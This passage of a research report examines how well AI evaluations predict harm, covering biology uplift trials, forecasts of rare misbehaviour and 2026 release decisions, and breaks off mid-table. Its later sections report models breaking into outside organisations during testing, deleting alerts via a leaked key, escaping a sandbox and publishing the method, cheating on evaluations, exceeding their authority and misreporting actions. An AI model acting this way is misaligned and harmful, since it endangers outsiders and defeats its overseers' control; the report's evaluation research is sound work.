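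OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use software, as High capability in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. But its earlier models had been close to that threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking important. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same precautionary grounds.

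OpenAI's written tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that have gone wrong | 40% (average) | All models scored higher, but ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier ones |
| 108 questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 42% (median of 19 scientists with PhDs) | ChatGPT agent did best, but no model reached the baseline |
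| Questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile of PhDs); 80% (experts' consensus) | All models scored between the two baselines |

Even GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, beat the average human on the virology questions, so that test couldn't have separated models that needed safeguards from those that didn't. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, added some evidence of a real change. It chose ten very difficult questions that depend on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5.

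Anthropic also ran trials with people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten members. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points, according to *Claude 4*, a primer that summarises Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic considered the ratio between the scores, 2.53, too close to its threshold of 2.8 to rule out the danger.

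If those margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio could be anything from about 1.4 to 4.4, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. A threshold stated as a ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the internet group had averaged more than 36%, no model could have reached a ratio of 2.8, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked whether evaluations like these measure the risk of an amateur developing a weapon. Anthropic called its planning trials imperfect proxies, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. Its only laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which showed no benefit from Claude. The tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic therefore agreed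 to co-sponsor a larger laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Novices in a laboratory

Both organisations helped to fund the largest trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, using only harmless materials, they worked on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

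The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, chosen before the trial, was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
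| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

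Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

The result contrasts with a study of computer-based tasks that used models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems.

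| Study | What people produced | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers, code and designs on a computer | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 | A written plan | 2.53 |
| Hong and colleagues | Results in a laboratory, for a typical task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the studies measured success differently and recruited different people. Zhang's team also had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written questions. But such a large drop from computer-based to laboratory tasks is good evidence that written tests overstated how much these models helped novices with practical work.

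### Did the trial show that the precaution was a mistake?

Critics of the 2025 safeguards have a good case. The trial measured what the written tests were supposed to predict, with safety filters switched off. Its participants were the kind of people the companies' thresholds concerned, which were novices for OpenAI and people with basic technical backgrounds for Anthropic. The group with AI had access to Opus 4, the model Anthropic had restricted, and completed the core tasks slightly less often than the group without AI. Even the upper end of the interval, 2.62, is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, although that threshold applied to plan scores, not laboratory success.

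Defenders can reply that the companies never claimed to have shown a danger, only that they couldn't rule one out. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Using whichever internet-group success rate fits best in each case, the observed result is about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds, and about six times as likely as if it tripled them. This is only weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is stronger evidence against a large one.

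Defenders also argue that novices are the wrong people to study. The seven experts whom OpenAI asked to try ChatGPT agent thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because its mistakes could waste months of a less experienced person's time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this only for growing cells, and nearly all their participants had very little experience. The argument is a good reason to worry about trained users, but it doesn't support a claim about novices, and OpenAI's threshold concerned novices.

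The trial bears more directly on Anthropic's decision than on OpenAI's, because ChatGPT agent was not on its list of models and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. Participants may also have got less out of the models than an attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help more.

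The trial is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, and so against treating a high written score as a sign of one. It does not show that adding safeguards was wrong, because the companies had to decide before the trial had results, the possible harm was enormous, and the safeguards blocked only a narrow range of requests. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without them. But a developer can say "we can't rule it out" about almost any model, so it also needs to state what result would rule it out. Anthropic, for example, could have announced beforehand that it would lift the safeguards if a laboratory trial excluded an uplift of 2.8, and the result would then have had a clear consequence.

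Newer models have since made the question less urgent for current releases. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, and kept the Level 3 protections. This does not show that the 2025 decision was right, because Opus 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.

### Designing a more informative trial

How large a trial has to be depends on the smallest effect that would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a framework for such studies, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They recommend choosing the smallest dangerous uplift in advance, for example a factor of five, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, detecting a fivefold increase would take roughly 45 people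 per group, and detecting a doubling would take about 440. The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough to detect a fivefold increase and ruled one out, but it was far too small to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling.

Most earlier trials were even smaller, and their results were unstable. Vaccaro and colleagues list two of Anthropic's planning trials that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose uplift was 2.1 in one and 1.5 in the other.

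The framework also requires a third group of results, from the AI working alone, which can show whether people could get more out of it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. The novices were therefore not getting the best out of the models, and practice could increase their uplift even if the models stayed the same.

If a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming that a model is safe. This test checks whether the whole plausible range of effects is below the dangerous level. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that shows the need for it. The developer, Reflection, compared novices who used its Beam model to plan the reconstruction of a virus with novices who used a rival model, Kimi K3. Citing the small sample and one extreme result, Reflection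 concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But a small sample is a reason to withhold that conclusion, and a comparison between two models can't show whether either is more useful than the internet. The trial involved no laboratory work, but Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

The uplift ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability. But if the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a group of ten people working without it will have no successes about half the time. A small trial could easily produce an infinite ratio by chance, so trial reports should give the two success rates as well as the ratio.

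### Choosing a safe task that predicts a dangerous one

No one can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a proxy task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a systematic way to choose proxies. Experts would describe each task by 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge of chemistry it requires and how easily others could detect it, and a formula would use the descriptions to score how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

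The worked example pairs designing a protocol for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dangerous materials. The similarity is 0.78, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. These figures are illustrative, because the formula's settings were assumed rather than estimated from data. With the same settings, a proxy with no similarity at all would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The paper also uses two different standards for validity. In the main text, a proxy must account for more than 25% of the variation in the target, which means a correlation above 0.5, while in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which accounts for only about 6%.

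Researchers also can't measure uplift on the dangerous tasks themselves, so they validate proxies against other safe tasks and assume that the same relationship holds for the dangerous ones. They can extrapolate less by testing tasks that come progressively closer to the dangerous ones, from written questions to plans to laboratory work with harmless organisms. The 2025 studies suggest that predictions fail at the step from plans to laboratory work.

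That step may become easier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes a demonstration in which an OpenAI model wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. An attacker with such equipment would need less manual skill, so computer-based scores might predict laboratory success better than they did for Hong's novices. Researchers would need to recheck any proxy they had validated on people working by hand.

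Vaccaro and colleagues would also like to forecast uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and run trials with people only when the forecast is high. Such forecasts require separate trial results for many models. Hong's participants could switch between models from three companies, so the trial gives one figure for all of them and can't show whether higher-scoring models help more. A better design would randomly assign each participant to the internet alone or to one of four models with very different written scores. With groups as large as Hong's, it would need about 385 people. If success in the laboratory did not rise with the written score, developers would have little reason to set a threshold on that score.

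## Comparing predicted with observed behaviour in released models

A developer can forecast how often a model will misbehave, release it, and count how often it misbehaves with real users. This tests predictive validity directly, whereas laboratory trials are a proxy for harm that nobody can observe. However, the method mostly applies to safety evaluations rather than capability evaluations. The outcome being predicted is a bad reply, which is far less serious than a disaster.

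### Counting misbehaviour after release

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before release, forecast the rate of a precisely defined behaviour, such as 20 replies per 100,000 that help a user commit a crime.
2. After release, take a random sample of real conversations.
3. Have a monitor, usually another AI model, flag the behaviour in the sample, and correct the count for the monitor's errors.
4. Compare the corrected rate with the forecast.

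The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of bad replies that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose a monitor flags 26 replies per 100,000, detects 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000. The true rate of bad replies is then about (26 − 10) ÷ 0.8 = 20 per 100,000. If the false-alarm rate is actually 15 per 100,000, the true rate is only about 14. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore change the estimate substantially.

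Reviewers can find the false alarms by reading the flagged replies, but missed cases are harder to find. In this example the monitor misses four per 100,000 replies, so a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 unflagged replies to find one.

### Why ordinary test sets miss rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of showing no misbehaviour. Yet ten million conversations with users will produce about 100 cases. A developer would have to test about 300,000 typical conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

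Developers often test difficult prompts instead of typical ones. This uncovers more failures, but the failure rate no longer predicts how often users will see them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

Asking each question only once also misses failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

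### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise in a regular way as the set gets larger. Their forecasting method works as follows:

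1. Collect test queries of the kind that users will send, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1 in 1,000 queries, and the tenth-highest marks the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
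5. Extend the line to the top 1 in 100,000, and convert that score back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For an invented example, suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest has one in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold, and the forecast continues that pattern:

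| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18% |

Even if the developer never saw a harmful reply in testing, it should expect at least one of 100,000 queries to produce one fairly easily.

Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, which is a more dangerous mistake than being too high.

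The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, so the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply, and its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. More seriously, the tests involved no real users. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries, and the "deployment" was a larger batch from the same source. The results therefore support the extrapolation only where users ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

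### Estimating still rarer behaviour

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate elicitation probabilities, and Angell and colleagues have since used it. They alter a model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's probability of answering harmfully is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate a probability of that size from 500 samples, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

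Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability from about one in 8 million to 28%. A developer that tests one wording of each request may learn little about the others. The team could still predict the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%. But this test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests would have had versions in both parts.

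Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion and checked them against independent reference values. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than models that must pass evaluations before release. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method that needs only ordinary access to a model, so it works on commercial ones. However, the method generates its own artificial prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. None of these studies compared its estimates with what happened after a release.

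### Replaying real conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which re-run past conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then compared the method's forecasts with how several GPT-5 models behaved in real use.

Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so that the observed rates can be compared with the forecast. Replaying real conversations also makes the model less likely to think it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about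 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

For GPT-5.4, the team compared its forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
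| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replaying predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases where OpenAI also had results from difficult prompts. Those results predicted the direction in only seven, about what chance would give.

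The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the observed rates. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

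### Beating the assumption that nothing will change

Across 60 comparisons, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts are, because some faults are common in every model and others are always rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the observed rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and at about 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

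Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that replaying would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. Replaying scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, so the prediction failed. Replaying did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favours replaying, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. But developers most need to know about changes, which a forecast of no change can never predict.

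The evidence that replaying gives better rate estimates than difficult prompts is also fairly weak. The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved its method after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts beat the estimates from difficult prompts in seven of nine categories, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). After the team corrected errors in the analysis, the final p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

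Their rates are also the grader's raw counts, uncorrected for its mistakes. Using the same grader before and after release cancels out some errors but can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true rates are 2 per 100,000 in the replay and 8 per 100,000 in real use, and the grader adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The measured rates would be 12 and 18, which differ by a factor of 1.5, although the true rates differ by a factor of four.

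A grader counts only the behaviours on its list, so Williams and colleagues also search the replayed replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures that nobody foresees, which is to search real conversations after release for signs in users' responses that the model did something wrong.

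OpenAI has continued to use such forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimates rates of disallowed content from conversations that resemble real use, and it reports a simulation for GPT-6 Astra based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate those systems' responses. When that model was given the original conversation, the code and records of past responses, a detector mistook the imitation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

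### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its conversations, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for five OpenAI models were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The forecasts were far less accurate for behaviours connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, because WildChat is mostly short chats.

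This result is useful for outside evaluators, but it isn't an independent replication, because Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and checked their forecasts against the company's private records. An outsider could make the same forecasts for any model but would need the developer's cooperation to check them.

### From everyday faults to severe harm

A developer can't compare predicted with observed behaviour for a model it withholds, which is the problem of selective labels again. Released models have active safeguards, so their observed rates are evidence about Y1, not about unrestricted risk. Sheahan and Carroll also kept OpenAI's usual safeguards on in the replay, which makes the comparison fair. Tests of the model alone, such as those OpenAI ran without system-level safeguards for the GPT-5.6 preview, must be checked against a different outcome.

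The sample may also underrepresent dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects to the models directly. Someone planning a crime would have good reason to use one of those excluded routes. People who knew that the old model couldn't break into a network also had little reason to ask it to, so the old conversations may contain few of the requests that a more capable model will attract.

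Rare failures are also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards. If all such failures came from the one conversation in 1,000 that concerns hacking or biology, replaying a million of those would produce about 100 failures. This works only if the developer can identify the risky conversations and if past conversations resemble future ones.

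Sheahan and Carroll found one sign that results for ordinary faults might carry over to severe ones. They used a model to judge 15 models' replies to WildChat prompts, then compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may also depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. If so, the two methods agree because they measure much the same thing.

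Even a perfect forecast of the rate of dangerous replies would not test the later steps between an evaluation score and harm. The rate would be the same whether ten replies explaining an attack went to ten curious students or to one capable criminal.

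## Evidence from incidents, restricted releases and open-weight models

In 2026, AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations, so evaluators now have evidence from a few outcomes more serious than a bad reply. They can also use the year's release decisions, results from models tested with their safeguards off, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

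### Four release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or withheld at least four models in 2026, three because of their cybersecurity abilities and one because of its behaviour in tests.

| Model | Test results | Decision and access | Observed since | Not observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Passed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, but solved nothing in an outside test of longer operations | Treated as High; open to logged-in users, with monitoring, and identity checks for heavy cyber use | OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards at each later launch | Misuse without the safeguards |
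| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Selected partners only, for defence | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on UK AISI's tests | What the public would have done with it |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Exploited every known flaw in one test, and found new ones in hardened targets | Critical; public release with safeguards, advanced cyber functions for vetted testers | More out-of-scope attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's simulations | Criminal use of the advanced functions |
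| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | More deceptive than its predecessor, and prone to exceed its authority | Withheld | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Its behaviour with real users |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for its High level, and it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there. In the simulated attacks, one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, so a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time. Such a generous pass mark reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model but raises the risk of a false alarm. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage operations, so a gate based on that test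 would not have flagged it.

Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not rated High because its performance was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI links to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three successes and could easily be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in the simulated attacks, where the number of scenarios passed rose from 8 to 12.

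The restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex were mild. Most users could use its cyber abilities by default, and according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that looked suspicious could be rerouted to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic, by contrast, gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners. A study that recorded both models as "restricted" would combine two very different interventions, and its estimate of the effect of restriction would not apply to either one.

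The restricted release of Mythos Preview also can't count for or against Anthropic's thresholds, because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to the model's system card. Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict the model after seeing it find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. The other evidence of its abilities was strong but uneven. It solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from a public benchmark, but outside testers reported that it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (an isolated test computer).

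That release is useful for validation because Anthropic's classifiers flag possible misuse by the partners without blocking it, so the company can see what follows a flagged request. But the partners are vetted defenders, so nearly all the flags will be false alarms, and the same flags might be correct much more often among unvetted users.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety evaluation results rather than its cyber ability. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Because the model was not released, nobody can check those results against real use.

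Its successor provides only limited evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has therefore released at least three models at Critical, which is more than in September, but all had safeguards, so none shows the risk of an unrestricted release.

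### Break-ins during testing

The most serious known outcomes of 2026 came before any release decision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into attacks. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

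Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying ability, and had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access. Evaluators create such conditions to estimate the risk a model poses without restrictions, but here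 the conditions also exposed outsiders to harm.

Earlier evaluations had shown this kind of behaviour. In one of OpenAI's exercises for GPT-5.3-Codex, alerts stopped the model from finishing. It found a key in a log file, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model kept trying similar methods. An early version of Mythos Preview was told to escape a sandbox and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. UK AISI tested models for cheating in cyber evaluations and found that all of them tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

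These observations were warnings, but none was a forecast of how often an agent would attack an outside organisation during a test. The failure lay more in what people predicted from the measurements than in the measurements themselves. OpenAI described the log-file episode mainly as a sign of skill. A developer could have considered what the same behaviour would do on a network with a weak boundary, recorded a probability of such an attack and set its containment accordingly.

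Anthropic has documented a clearer miss. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, and an early version passed on 24 February. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a model asked to stop a single evaluation shut down similar ones for every user. Anthropic admits that it had not known how much risk these versions posed. Its automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the problems occurred. The company could see that the review had missed something because the model had passed and staff were using it. The incidents did far less harm than release gates are meant to prevent.

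The break-ins also show that a model can cause harm without being released, although calculations for withheld models usually assume that they cause none. OpenAI never released the unnamed model that attacked Hugging Face, so a table based on public releases would list it as withheld and harmless. Withholding a model prevents only the harm that its release would have added. Y1, the outcome under restriction, can still be severe harm if the model escapes while the developer is testing it.

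But an outcome during testing can't substitute for Y0, the outcome of an unrestricted release. The test was more dangerous than ordinary use in some respects. The agents had instructions to develop attacks, hundreds of them ran together, and OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. The test was less dangerous in other respects, because no criminal was directing the agents and OpenAI could shut them down.

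### Why counts of incidents are hard to compare

A count of incidents becomes a rate only when someone divides it by the number of opportunities. UK AISI published that number: 10 of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. This rate applies to one challenge and a mixture of models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, which makes Mythos 5 look much worse. If Mythos 5 had made 100 of the runs and Sol only 12, however, both would have averaged about 0.17 actions per run. (That split is invented.)

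The count also depends on the unit used. UK AISI's case could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or 700 misbehaving agents.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after the earliest one. By 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) had reported new cases from two outside testing organisations, and Rai wrote in September that OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past actions and might find more. The most recent months will therefore tend to look safer than they were, because investigators have had less time to examine them.

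Suppose that one company makes 100,000 test runs, detects 80% of break-ins and reports ten. Another makes 1,000 runs, detects 20% and reports one. (These figures are invented.) The estimated rates are

10 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 100,000 = 12.5 per 100,000 runs

1 ÷ 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 500 per 100,000 runs

The first company reports ten times as many incidents as the second, although its break-in rate is one-fortieth of the second's. Ranking companies by reported incidents would also give them a reason not to look for incidents.

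Even a well-measured rate can go out of date. UK AISI has changed the security of its evaluations, so the 8% rate no longer predicts what would happen there. Incidents remain strong evidence on the narrower question of whether something is possible. One confirmed break-in disproves the claim that agents under test will stay inside their sandbox, however many runs there were. To support claims about frequency, developers would have to publish the number of runs, the tools and safeguards in each, and the share of transcripts that someone checked.

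### Tests with safeguards off

Evaluators can count every run in a closed simulation, so their results have a denominator. Three tests compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on whether a model exceeds its authority, and they disagree about which model is worse:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
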